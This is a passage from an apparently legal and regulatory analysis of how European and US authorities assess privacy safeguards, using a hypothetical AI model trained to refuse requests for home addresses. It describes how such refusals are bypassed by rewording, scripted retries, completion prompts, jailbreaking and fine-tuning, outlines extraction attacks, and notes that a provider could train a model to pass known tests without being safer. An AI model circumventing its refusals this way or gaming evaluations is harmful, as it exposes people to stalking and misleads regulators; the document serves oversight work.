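Instagram's blocking and reporting tools had the same weakness. A child can report an abusive message only after receiving it, and can't use Instagram to block a phone call. The Data Protection Commission did not reject such tools in general, since their adequacy depends on how likely and severe the harm is. The same objection would apply to an AI provider's form for reporting leaked addresses, because a stalker would already have the address by the time the victim filled it in.

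Other measures turned out to be weaker than Meta had suggested:

- Meta cited software that detects abuse without any action by the child. The authority found a company blog post from February 2021 which said that Meta did not use such technology to look for hate speech or bullying in direct messages.
- It cited a prototype from a child safety hackathon, but did not explain whether Instagram had ever used it.
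- It cited rate limits and pattern detection against scraping, but Stier had collected details from thousands of profiles anyway.
- It described the process of switching to a business account as a safeguard, because the screens informed the child. The authority thought the process had increased the risk. It filled in the contact details automatically, and each screen had one large blue button that made the information easy to skip.

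Meta did take one step that the authority considered effective. It removed the contact details from the source code in March 2019, but put them back in August 2020 without telling users, and removed them again around November 2020. The first removal also damaged Meta's legal argument to the authority that publishing the details this way had been necessary. Meta's own security team had told Stier that it was not.

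Meta also relied on an expert, Mr Berglas, who considered the risks low. The Data Protection Commission agreed with him that contact details in the source code may not have increased the specific risk of grooming. It disagreed about fraud, because criminals can use a phone number or email address to trick its owner into revealing more. It concluded that his report did not cover the risks comprehensively. Meta's internal assessment had already listed grooming, abuse and trafficking as possible and severe consequences of contact between children and dangerous people.

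Meta had not carried out an impact assessment under Article 35. Late in the investigation, it argued that the internal document, a "legitimate interests assessment" written mainly to justify using the data at all, served the same purpose. The authority disagreed. It imposed ten fines totalling €405 million, including €50 million for two breaches of Article 25(1) and €90 million for the two missing impact assessments. According to *Instagram fined €405M over children's data*, an entry in an online tracker, the Irish register still listed the fine as pending appeal in September 2026.

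### TikTok's defaults and its unverified parents

The Irish decision made no finding against TikTok over its age checks, but it found that the app's settings for under-18s breached Article 25 during five months of 2020. New users saw a pop-up that invited them to "Go Private" or "Skip", so TikTok claimed that they had made a choice and that children's accounts were not public by default.

A child who tapped "Skip" got a public account. According to the Data Protection Commission, anyone could see the child's videos unless the child changed the settings, and TikTok switched on comments and two features for reusing the videos. When the child posted a public video, another pop-up asked for confirmation, with "Post Now" in black and "cancel" in light grey. The Commission did not accept TikTok's claim that accounts weren't public by default. This seems right, since a child who skips a question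 hasn't really decided to make their videos public.

TikTok also listed behind-the-scenes protections, such as keeping videos by under-16s out of its main recommendation feed. It objected that the Data Protection Commission had no evidence of dangerous people using the platform in the way the commission feared. The commission replied that the risk alone obliged a controller to take measures against such misuse. On that reasoning, a provider could not defend an untested assistant by pointing out that nobody has yet used it to find a victim.

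The other fault was in "Family Pairing", a safety feature that let an adult link an account to a child's and manage some of the child's settings. The child had to scan the adult's QR code and confirm the link, but TikTok did not check whether the adult was a parent. TikTok said that adults could not choose settings less protective than the child's own, but an adult could turn on direct messages for a child over 16, even if the child had turned them off. An inspector could have tested TikTok's claim with two phones. The Data Protection Commission regarded contact that overrode a child's settings in this way as unauthorised processing.

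TikTok made new accounts of under-16s private by default in January 2021, after the period under investigation. The Data Protection Commission found that TikTok had breached Articles 25(1) and 25(2), among others, and gave it three months to comply. Compliance Week attributes €165 million of the €345 million fine to breaches of Articles 5 and 25, and €180 million to breaches of the rules on informing users.

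### The "View As" breach

Facebook's "View As" feature let users check their privacy settings by seeing their own page as another person would. According to the Data Protection Commission, Facebook introduced a new function for uploading videos in July 2017. When someone used it together with "View As" and a tool for birthday greetings, the software generated a token for the wrong person. A token is a coded identifier that the software accepts as proof of who a user is.

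If an attacker viewed his own page as his contact Anna would see it, the video function gave him a token with full permissions for Anna's account. He could then use her account to view her page as her friend Ben would see it, obtain Ben's token, and continue from there. The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)* (2024) reports that attackers automated this in September 2018. Within two weeks they had entered about 29 million accounts, about 3 million of them in the European Economic Area. Facebook's security staff noticed an unusual rise in video uploads and removed the faulty function.

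The design relied on the assumption that whoever held a token was entitled to everything it opened. The authority found that Meta had violated Article 25(2) because the tokens gave broader access than their purpose required. A token valid only for uploading a video would have limited the damage even if an unauthorized person held it. The authority also found that Meta had violated Article 25(1) by not using more appropriate measures to secure the processing. It fined the company €130 million under Article 25(1), €110 million under Article 25(2), and €11 million for poorly reporting and documenting the data breach.

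Each of the three features may have worked well on its own, so separate tests could have missed the fault, which stayed in place for 14 months before the attack. AI assistants also gain new features after release. If the invented provider tested refusals in plain chat and later added web search or a memory of past conversations, the old results would not cover refusals with those features in use.

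### What an authority needs to prove about technology

Meta and TikTok lost largely because of facts that a lawyer can follow, such as dates, default settings and their own statements. The Polish case against the retailer Morele.net required more technical judgement. In 2018 intruders obtained data on about 2.2 million of its customers, some of whom received fraudulent text messages asking for a small extra payment. The Polish authority considered the company's login protection for staff too weak and its monitoring of unusual traffic inadequate, and fined it 2.8 million złoty (roughly €650,000) in 2019.

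Morele.net argued that its security had been appropriate and that the authority had condemned it without expert evidence. A Warsaw court sided with the authority, but in February 2023 Poland's Supreme Administrative Court overturned both that judgment and the fine. It held that deciding whether security measures suit the risk requires specialist knowledge, and that the authority had not put the necessary evidence, such as an expert opinion, into the file.

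After the company won, the authority reopened the case, again found the company's security inadequate, and in early 2024 imposed a higher fine of about 3.8 million złoty (roughly €870,000).

The Polish ruling can be reconciled with C-340/21, which put the burden of proof on the controller and did not always require an expert report. An authority that rejects a controller's technical defence must still be able to explain why, using evidence the controller can contest. This could be hard for trained-in safeguards, because many officials can recognise a missing second login step but far fewer can judge whether a provider fine-tuned its model competently.

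### Two American claims about trained models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has challenged claims about trained models under consumer protection law. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, and a factual claim about a product can be deceptive if the seller had no reasonable basis for making it. This rule only stops companies from advertising what they can't support and, unlike Article 25, doesn't require them to build any particular protection into their products.

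In December 2024 the FTC announced a complaint against IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software. The company had advertised "zero gender or racial bias", one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, and training on millions of faces. According to the complaint, the training images showed only about 100,000 people, and the company had used software to create variants of those images. In public tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, IntelliVision's algorithms were not among the hundred best performers, and their error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth.

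IntelliVision also claimed that nobody could fool its system with a photo or video of someone's face. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this resistance claim.

Andrew Ferguson, an FTC commissioner, supported the case but did not want it to settle what "bias" means. Unequal error rates are one possible definition, but people disagree about whether it is the best. IntelliVision had not said which definition it was using, so Ferguson thought it had to be able to support its claim under every reasonable one. A provider that promises to protect "private information" without defining the term would be in the same position.

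The FTC's complaint against Workado, announced in April 2025, concerned a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Workado advertised it as 98% accurate, but in independent testing it was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose text. Tossing a coin would score 50% on average. Workado had said that it trained the model on a broad range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the training had prepared the model only for academic writing.

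Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations, and neither company paid a fine. The settlements forbid them to make such claims without competent and reliable evidence, and Workado also had to notify customers. A company that violates an FTC order can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

These claims were easy to refute because they were specific and outsiders could measure the results. A tester who knows who wrote each text can count the errors and doesn't need to imagine a clever attacker. The gap between 98% and 53% is so large that even 100 texts would be enough to confirm it. The company's own records can show how many people are in a training set. The FTC also didn't have to prove how well a product worked in every situation, because a seller breaks the rule by making a claim without a reasonable basis.

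A company could wrongly conclude that it should advertise less precisely. Vague claims give some protection against a charge of deceptive advertising, but less under the GDPR, where the burden of proof does not depend on what a company has advertised.

### The same faults in a claim about refusals

The invented provider could make all of these mistakes with its assistant that refuses to give out addresses. Its file might begin by listing a safety team, an ethics policy and a partnership with a victims' charity. A regulator who followed the Instagram decision would ask which of these measures changes the assistant's answer when a stalker types in a name. If the provider can't say, the measures are too generic to count for much.

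The 3,000 tests might all be single, polite requests, although the operator of a chat assistant can foresee that users will reword a refused request and try again. Even if the assistant gave out an address in only 1 of every 1,000 attempts, and the attempts were independent, someone who used a script to make 1,000 attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one address. The people who scraped Facebook exploited the same weakness by making so many lookups that the failures didn't matter.

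The provider might also have run its tests a year and four updates ago. Instagram's source code shows how a working protection can disappear when someone changes the product for another reason. An update can weaken a trained-in refusal in the same way. A regulator can easily check whether the tests are out of date by comparing the version number on the test report with the version now in use.

Finally, the provider might have tested the assistant only in English and then told customers across Europe that it "protects private addresses". The provider could narrow the claim to English or extend the tests to the other languages. Narrowing the claim is cheaper and may be enough to avoid deceiving customers. But if the provider sells the assistant in Poland, people there whose addresses are at risk still need a safeguard that works in Polish.

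## Judging a claim about personal data held in a model

The hypothetical provider might go further and claim that its model contains no private addresses. European data protection authorities have had to decide how to judge such claims, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. If a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, a company can store and sell it without needing a legal basis, and people can't demand that the company erase their data from it.

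The authorities' method is the closest precedent for judging a trained-in safeguard. In both cases, a company claims that its weights have a property that nobody can confirm by reading them, and attackers may try to prove the company wrong.

In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, and how a company could demonstrate anonymity. The Board replied that December, in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), that such models are not always anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case. The Opinion does not cover Article 25, on data protection by design, although it calls such design "an essential safeguard" for authorities to assess. Applying the Opinion's method to a trained-in refusal therefore means reasoning by analogy.

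### Refusing to disclose an address and not holding it

Suppose the sentence "Maria Nowak lives at 14 Lipowa Street" appeared on several websites in the training data. The trained model may give a high probability to "14 Lipowa Street" after the words "Maria Nowak lives at". The provider then fine-tunes the model on refusals. When a user asks for Maria's address, the model now politely refuses, and the provider records the refusal as a success.

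Fine-tuning a model to refuse requests for a person's address may leave the association between the person's name and street almost unchanged. Someone with a copy of the weights can feed in the start of a sentence that would state the address, instead of asking for it, and read off the most probable next tokens.

The EDPB describes measures that a company adds to the model itself to make personal data harder to obtain through queries. These measures may not stop anyone from extracting the data directly. A trained-in refusal fits this description well, so the provider's 3,000 refusals are evidence only about how hard the data is to obtain through queries.

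### How attackers recover training data

*Regurgitation* happens when a model's output repeats its training data. It can happen by accident, as when a user pastes the first lines of an old club newsletter and the model completes the page, including the treasurer's address. It can also be an attack, in which someone tries thousands of openings and keeps the outputs that look real.

With *membership inference*, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. A model often assigns higher probability to text from its training data than to similar new text, so its error on the training text is lower. The attacker compares the model's average error on a sentence about Maria with its average error on similar sentences about invented people. If the error for Maria is unusually low, her sentence was probably in the data. If the data came from a cancer clinic, her presence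 in it reveals that she was a patient.

*Model inversion* means using a model's responses to infer characteristics of its training data. For example, an attacker can start with a grey image and repeatedly change it to raise a face recognition model's confidence that it shows a certain employee. The image may come to resemble the employee's face.

These attacks require different kinds of access. Anyone with an account can try to make an assistant repeat its training data, but membership inference works best with exact probabilities, which a chat window doesn't show.

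### The two-part test

Under the EDPB's test, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of someone obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. This must hold for every person whose data the company used in training. A claim about how often a model reveals personal data averages over requests, so a provider can meet it and still fail the anonymity test if the model reveals one person's address every time someone asks for it.

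The Board gives no number for "insignificant". Authorities have to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time, the available technology and the other information an attacker could get. They also have to consider people who are not meant to have the model, such as a thief who copies the weights. So the evaluation should cover direct access to the model, even if the provider offers only a chat window.

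How much testing an authority should expect depends on who can access the model. If anyone can use it, an unknown number of people may try an unknown range of attacks. If only a company's employees can use it, the authority may accept less testing and weaker resistance to attack. The company has to document its case either way.

Some models are designed to reproduce personal data, so the companies that make them can't call them anonymous. One example is a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice in order to imitate it.

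### Design, analysis and testing

The EDPB lists evidence that an authority can look for, and says that no item is conclusive. Much of it concerns the model's design. The authority should ask how the company chose its sources and whether it removed or disguised personal data before training. The training method also matters. A company can try to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns individual examples too closely, or use differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can change what the model learns. Measures that affect the model's outputs also count, but they have the weakness already described.

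To judge a claim about home addresses, an inspector could ask whether the provider excluded people-search websites and removed repeated copies of the same page. The inspector could also ask whether the provider ran software to delete street addresses, and how many the software missed.

The authority should then check that the engineers built what the design describes, using code reviews and internal or external audits. A design document can look convincing even if a filter it describes was never switched on.

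Finally, the authority should consider the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of the provider's tests. The Board says that success against widely known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". If a model withstands every published method of membership inference, that is little evidence that it would withstand model inversion, and no guarantee that it would withstand a method invented next year. Tests alone therefore can't establish an absence claim. At best, they support claims that the model resists particular attacks, and the provider has to combine these with good reasons for thinking that the addresses never got into the weights.

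The authority can conclude that the company has failed to meet its accountability obligations under Article 5(2) if the company's file does not convince it that the measures were effective. It doesn't have to extract an address from the model first. This matches the burden of proof in C-340/21, and it may be the Board's most useful point for regulators without the staff to attack a model themselves.

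### Hamburg's view that language models store no personal data

In July 2024, five months before the Opinion, the Hamburg authority's discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (HmbBfDI, 2024) argued that large language models do not store personal data. According to the paper, a model doesn't contain the name "Mia Müller", because software splits it into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The weights represent, among other things, that in some contexts "Mü" is followed more often by "ller" than by "he", which would make *Mühe*, the German for "effort". On this view, the tokens contain no information about a person, and the relationships between them reflect patterns in the language.

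The authority contrasts this with what the CJEU has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of these points to a particular person or something that belongs to them. The Danish authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical report, which contains conclusions drawn from personal data but not the data itself.

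The argument from tokens seems to imply that an ordinary address book on a computer contains no personal data, because none of the ones and zeros that store it refers to Mia Müller. The HmbBfDI anticipates a similar comparison with encryption, and answers that a key restores an encrypted text completely, whereas nothing can restore all of a model's training data. That is true, but data protection law protects individuals, and if a model can reproduce one woman's address, it doesn't help her that the model has lost billions of other sentences.

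The EDPB disagreed with Hamburg on this point, without naming it. It holds that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, and that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that a model that has memorised personal data could itself count as personal data. Data about a person are still personal data after being published on the internet.

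The Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) has a better argument about effort. The law counts only means that are reasonably likely to be used to identify someone, and the authority doubts that extraction attacks qualify, because they take expertise, may be illegal in Germany, and require access to the training data to tell memorised text from invented text. Nasr and colleagues had reported an attack in 2023 that cost about $200. The authority objected that this figure covered the fees for 25 million queries but not the experts' time or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

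But this argument depends on circumstances that can change. It also fits some attackers poorly, because a stalker can check an address by going there, without the training data a researcher would need to prove that the model had memorised it. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) took a middle position in the same month. It regards the prompt as the means of identification, so whether anyone is reasonably likely to use it has to be decided separately for each application. A public chat assistant, where users can type any name, would then be harder to defend than a tool that only sorts invoices.

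The disagreement matters a good deal for a hospital that buys a model, but less for users. The HmbBfDI accepts that the GDPR covers an assistant's outputs, so disclosing someone's address is a problem on either view, and it recommends filters against extraction. For the hospital, the HmbBfDI holds that unlawful training by the developer does not affect the lawfulness of using the model. The EDPB expects the hospital to assess whether the developer trained the model unlawfully, at least if it still contains personal data.

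### CNIL's instructions and the PANAME library

The French authority, CNIL, has turned the Opinion into instructions for companies. Under its *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), a provider that trains a model on personal data must always analyse whether the GDPR applies to the model. In most cases, the provider will have to attack the model and document the results.

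CNIL lists warning signs that make such tests necessary. They include names and addresses in the training data, rare or repeated records, many parameters relative to the amount of data, and a model whose function is to generate text. The address assistant shows several of these. In one of CNIL's examples, an organisation trains a language model on unaltered text from the internet, and CNIL concludes that the model needs testing. A model with no warning signs may still have memorised some of its training data. A few quick prompts can reveal memorisation but can't rule it out.

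Rare records can create a privacy risk even in models that produce no text. CNIL describes a neural network that recognises household appliances from electricity use. If only a few homes in the training data had a certain appliance, the network may be noticeably more confident about those homes, and an attacker could use this to work out which households were included.

CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones. In one example, a hospital trains a language model on public text and then fine-tunes it on medical reports from which it has removed the patients' names. Simple queries extract personal data from the public text. The hospital can stop there, but then it has to assume that the medical reports are just as easy to extract. To claim that the reports are safer, it has to try the harder attacks. Regulators could apply the same rule to other trained-in safeguards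 and assume that they fail against any harder attacks the provider hasn't tried.

CNIL also distinguishes the model from the system around it, a distinction that also matters for trained-in and external safeguards. A company can build a system on a model that isn't anonymous and still argue that using the system falls outside the GDPR, for instance because filters modify the outputs and nobody can access the weights. CNIL always requires attack tests for this claim. The provider's 3,000 requests would be a small part of the evidence about the system.

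If someone extracts personal data from a supposedly anonymous model, the provider may have to notify CNIL within 72 hours. The provider isn't necessarily at fault if its analysis was sound and well documented and the attack relied on an unforeseeable advance. In serious cases, CNIL may order the provider to retrain or withdraw the model.

Many companies and authorities lack the skills to run these attacks. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced a project to build a software library for assessing whether a model processes personal data. CNIL started the project in June 2025 with the French cybersecurity agency, a government centre of expertise on digital platforms and a privacy research programme. By March 2026 the partners were looking for organisations to try the library, according to CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026). Two companies that report "no extraction" may currently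 have tried different attacks, so a shared library would make their results easier to compare, though it would test only the attacks included in it.

### The 2026 draft guidelines on anonymisation

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB tells authorities to apply the latest European guidance on anonymisation, which then dated from 2014. In July 2026 it adopted a draft replacement, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The public could comment on the draft until 30 October (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026).

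Following the CJEU's ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, the draft makes anonymity depend on who holds the data. The same file can be anonymous for a research institute but personal data for the hospital that sent it. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would add a similar idea to the definition of personal data. An AI provider's claim that its model is anonymous is therefore incomplete unless the provider specifies for whom it is anonymous.

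The draft also offers a way to tell whether an inference about a person depends on that person's records. Suppose a company processes two datasets in the same way, and they are identical except that one has nothing about John Smith. If someone can infer a fact about John equally well from either result, the inference comes from general patterns and doesn't count against anonymity. If the inference works only with the result that included his data, it depends on his records.

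For a language model, *A* would be the training. A model that has never seen Maria's address might still guess that a Maria Nowak lives in Poland, but probably not her street and house number. The comparison is exact but expensive, because the provider would have to train the model twice. Few would do that with a large model for one person. The EDPB accepts other evidence, such as tracing how someone drew the inference.

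Several other points in the draft would make an absence claim about addresses harder to defend:

- An attack can count as successful even if it works against only one person in a large dataset. The attacker must have enough confidence in the result, though. If a method gets one employee's salary right and nobody can tell whose, it doesn't count. An address is easier to check than a salary.
- The possible attackers include partners, friends and neighbours, who may already know a good deal about the victim.
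- The Board warns against assuming that nobody would have a motive, since motives are hard to assess and can change.
- A ban in the terms of service is not the same as a legal prohibition, and even a legal prohibition may not count if there is evidence that people ignore it.
- AI agents are likely to reduce the time and cost of re-identifying people.

The last two weaken Hamburg's argument that attacks don't matter because they take too much work and may be illegal. The Board also considers it good practice to reassess anonymous data periodically, because attacks improve and more information becomes available to combine with the data.

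### What authorities did with real assistants

Authorities have investigated several well-known assistants, but they have mostly examined documents, and mostly on questions other than what the model had memorised.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) investigated My AI, the chatbot that Snap added to Snapchat in 2023. In October 2023 it issued a preliminary notice saying that Snap might not have properly assessed the privacy risks, particularly to children. Snap revised its risk assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 after concluding from documents that the new version complied with the law. The case shows that an authority can get a company to think harder about risks, but a better assessment doesn't establish whether the chatbot behaves as predicted.

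The Irish authority handled Meta AI similarly. Meta wanted to train its models on public posts by adults in the EU, and paused the plan in 2024 at the authority's request. In May 2025 the authority announced that Meta had improved its notices to users, made it easier to object, and added measures such as de-identification and output filters. Meta then went ahead. The authority based its review on Meta's documents and commitments, which was partly unavoidable because the training had not yet happened. But it required Meta to report that October on how well the measures worked.

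Italy's case against OpenAI is the most informative, because the company relied on a trained-in refusal. *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision by the Italian authority, the Garante, recounts that the investigation started with press reports of a fault in March 2023 that showed ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. The Garante then sent two written requests for information and held a hearing. It asked, among other things, how people could have their data corrected or erased.

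OpenAI answered that it had trained its GPT models to refuse prompts about private and sensitive information, except about public figures, and it supplied example screenshots. At the hearing in April 2024, it said it honoured erasure requests by preventing ChatGPT from returning the data in conversations and by filtering the data out of the training of future models. It also argued that data should be considered "dematerialised" once software had split them into tokens, which resembles Hamburg's argument.

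None of this removes anything from the existing model's weights. A few screenshots show that the model refused those prompts on those occasions, and OpenAI chose which screenshots to send. Under the test the EDPB adopted in December 2024, they would be very weak evidence. But the Italian authority's decision doesn't settle whether they were sufficient, because its Article 25 charge concerned the lack of age checks.

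The dates of OpenAI's documents mattered more. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but its earliest draft impact assessment was from February 2023, and its assessment of its legal basis was undated. The Garante objected that neither document proved that OpenAI had identified a legal basis before it began to process the data. The Garante therefore used documents, or their absence, to argue a case it had opened on the basis of an observed incident.

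The Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the authority no longer had the power to make it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, while the case was still pending, and the court held that the case should have moved to Ireland then. The judge's written reasons show that she accepted OpenAI's objection about competence and did not examine the others. She therefore did not rule on the substance of the decision, although Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reported the next day that the ruling had overturned it. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment, finds the court's reasoning unpersuasive and warns of a gap in enforcement while a company is launching a product.

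The Italian authority did more of its own checking in the case of Replika, a companion chatbot from the American company Luka. In February 2023 it ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing press reports and tests of the app, which had given children unsuitable replies. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million over its legal basis for processing data, privacy notice and lack of age checks, and found that the age checks Luka had since introduced were still deficient. An official can test an age check by entering a false date of birth, but it would have been much harder to test whether Replika's model had memorised anything. The authority opened a separate inquiry into the model's training.

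In April 2025 the Irish authority opened an inquiry into the use of public posts on X to train Grok, so the evidence is about what went into the model rather than what it retains. In February 2026 the authority opened another inquiry, after people had used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. This inquiry started from observed harm, and the authority included Article 25 among the provisions it would examine.

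None of these authorities appears to have published an extraction test of an assistant's model. The EDPB's method therefore remains largely untried, and it is unclear how strict authorities will be when a company's evidence is good but incomplete.

### What is missing from the address file

The Opinion lists the documents that an authority should ideally find in a company's file. The invented provider has a description of its fine-tuning and a report of 3,000 requests with no disclosure. Against an absence claim, its file would look like this:

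| What the EDPB looks for | What the provider has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An impact assessment, or the reasons for not making one | Nothing | The whole document |
| Advice from the data protection officer, if the company has or should have one | Nothing | The advice, or an explanation of why no officer was necessary |
| Design measures for each source of training data, with the risks they respond to | A description of the fine-tuning | A list of sources, what the provider did about addresses in each, and which attackers it had in mind |
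| Measures throughout the model's life that kept personal data out or verified their absence | Nothing, since fine-tuning a refusal does neither | Records of filtering and of removing duplicates, and checks on the finished model |
| Evidence of resistance to attack, including who tested the model, when and how | 3,000 results | The testers, dates and methods, the ratio of training data to parameters, and any test of membership inference or direct extraction |
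| Information for customers and the public about remaining risks | Nothing | A statement of which addresses might still come out, and how |

The only test results in the file come from ordinary requests, the least relevant evidence of what the weights contain. For this reason, an authority could reject the claim that the model holds no personal data, even without querying the model.

The provider could write some of the missing documents now, such as the information for customers, but it can't recreate others. If nobody recorded which websites supplied the training text or what the filters removed, a reconstruction two years later will be weak evidence. An impact assessment written after the launch has the same problem as OpenAI's.

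The provider may do better to drop the claim that the model holds no personal data, and accept that it probably holds some addresses and that the GDPR applies to it. The provider would then need a legal basis and would have to handle erasure requests, possibly using unlearning methods, which try to remove information from the weights. But it would only have to defend the refusal as one protective measure among several, and the 3,000 tests would at least be relevant to that.

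## Obtaining the records and access to the model

Even if the hypothetical provider claims only that its assistant refuses requests for addresses, the regulator can't tell how the provider ran its tests just from knowing that 3,000 passed. Before testing anything, the regulator needs the test records and perhaps access to the model.

Data protection authorities already have some powers to obtain training records and access to a model. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, they can order a controller or processor to hand over information and give access to its premises and equipment. But a hospital that uses another company's model may have neither the weights nor the training records. The AI Act applies to the company that made the model. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, has been able to enforce the Act's rules for those models since 2 August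 2026.

### From documents to fines

The Act's duties depend on how much computation was used to train a model. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, and its provider must then meet transparency and copyright rules. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law currently treats the model as posing *systemic risk*, which means large-scale harm linked to the most advanced capabilities. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep it secure. It doesn't specify how reliably a trained refusal has to work.

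The Commission usually starts with documents. Under Article 91, it can demand records and information, and companies are legally required to answer. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine. Refusing to provide information is punishable on its own (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), so a provider could be fined for withholding its test records even if its model is safe.

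Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself on two grounds, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026. The Office can check whether a provider complies "where the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient". It can also investigate systemic risks across the EU, whether or not the documents have gaps, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

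A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. The dialogue could save time, because the provider may admit a flaw in its tests before anyone needs access to the weights.

If the Commission finds a problem, it can demand corrective measures under Article 93, which could include more refusal training or an output filter. In September 2026, a Commission spokesman confirmed that it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million.

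Before the European Commission imposes a fine, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the provider at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, but the total can't normally exceed ten years. In urgent cases, the Commission can act before opening proceedings, for instance by keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the law.

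### How far access can go

Under Article 92 and the implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026, the Commission may request the source code, the weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the state of the system while it runs. It may also request "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission needs a reason to request the weights if a simpler interface would be enough.

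These forms of access would reveal different things about the refusal to give out addresses.

| Access | What it could reveal that a chat window doesn't |
|---|---|
| Test records | The exact requests, answers and scoring rules, including failed runs that the provider left out of its summary |
| A programming interface (API) with the output filter off | How often the model itself refuses, over thousands of automated requests |
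| The probabilities of possible next tokens | How close the model came to disclosing an address when it refused |
| A version of the model without refusal training | Whether the model could give the addresses at all, and how much the training changed |
| Source code and hosting infrastructure | Whether a filter screens the answers, and whether test accounts get the same model as customers |
| Weights | Whether the refusal survives further fine-tuning or changes inside the model |
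| Other access that employees have | Internal complaints, known failures and results from earlier versions |

The regulation doesn't explicitly mention probabilities or model versions without refusal training, but the phrase about employees should cover both if the provider's staff can use them.

Access to token probabilities can save an evaluator a lot of work. Suppose the assistant refuses to disclose Maria Nowak's address. The evaluator can calculate how likely the assistant was to begin its answer with "14 Lipowa Street" by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens, each given the tokens before it. If these are 0.002, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the product is 0.00081, or about 1 in 1,200. With only a chat window, the evaluator would have to send the request about 1,200 times to expect one such answer. The true risk is somewhat higher, because the model could also give the address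 in other words.

A provider could grant access but make it too slow to use. At one request a minute, 100,000 tests would take 69 days. The European Commission can therefore specify minimum speeds in its decision. The provider must also not impose constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

The Commission may also have the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. A provider that could read the test questions could train the next version to refuse them. That version would then pass a repeat of the test without being safer for other users.

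The Commission can choose outside experts through an open call, from a standing list, through a procurement procedure, or directly from the scientific panel. When appointing them, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and what contracts they have had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The experts declare their interests and commit to confidentiality and security rules. The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the expert's independence is in serious doubt.

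Even this much access doesn't establish that the weights under examination are the ones customers use, which takes separate technical checks.

### Refusal training in the Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how a provider should show that a refusal works. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is more specific. It is part of a voluntary Code of Practice for providers of general-purpose models, published in July 2025. According to CSET, the main incentive to sign is a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators will take adherence to the Code as a sign of compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic supported the Code at the time, while Meta said it would not sign.

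Measure 5.1 of the chapter includes "fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests or provide unhelpful responses" among its examples of safety mitigations, so a trained-in refusal can count. But mitigations have to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the chapter's examples of such pressure are fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The provider also has to consider how it releases the model. If anyone can download the weights and fine-tune the refusal away, the refusal alone will hardly be robust enough.

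The provider must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. For a trained-in refusal, the most useful parts of the report are:

- the model's intended behaviour, including the topics on which it should refuse and the *system prompt*, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation starts;
- all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, with an explanation of how the provider ran and scored the tests;
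- a comparison of the risks with the mitigations in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out;
- each safety mitigation, how it meets the requirement of robustness, and its limitations;
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

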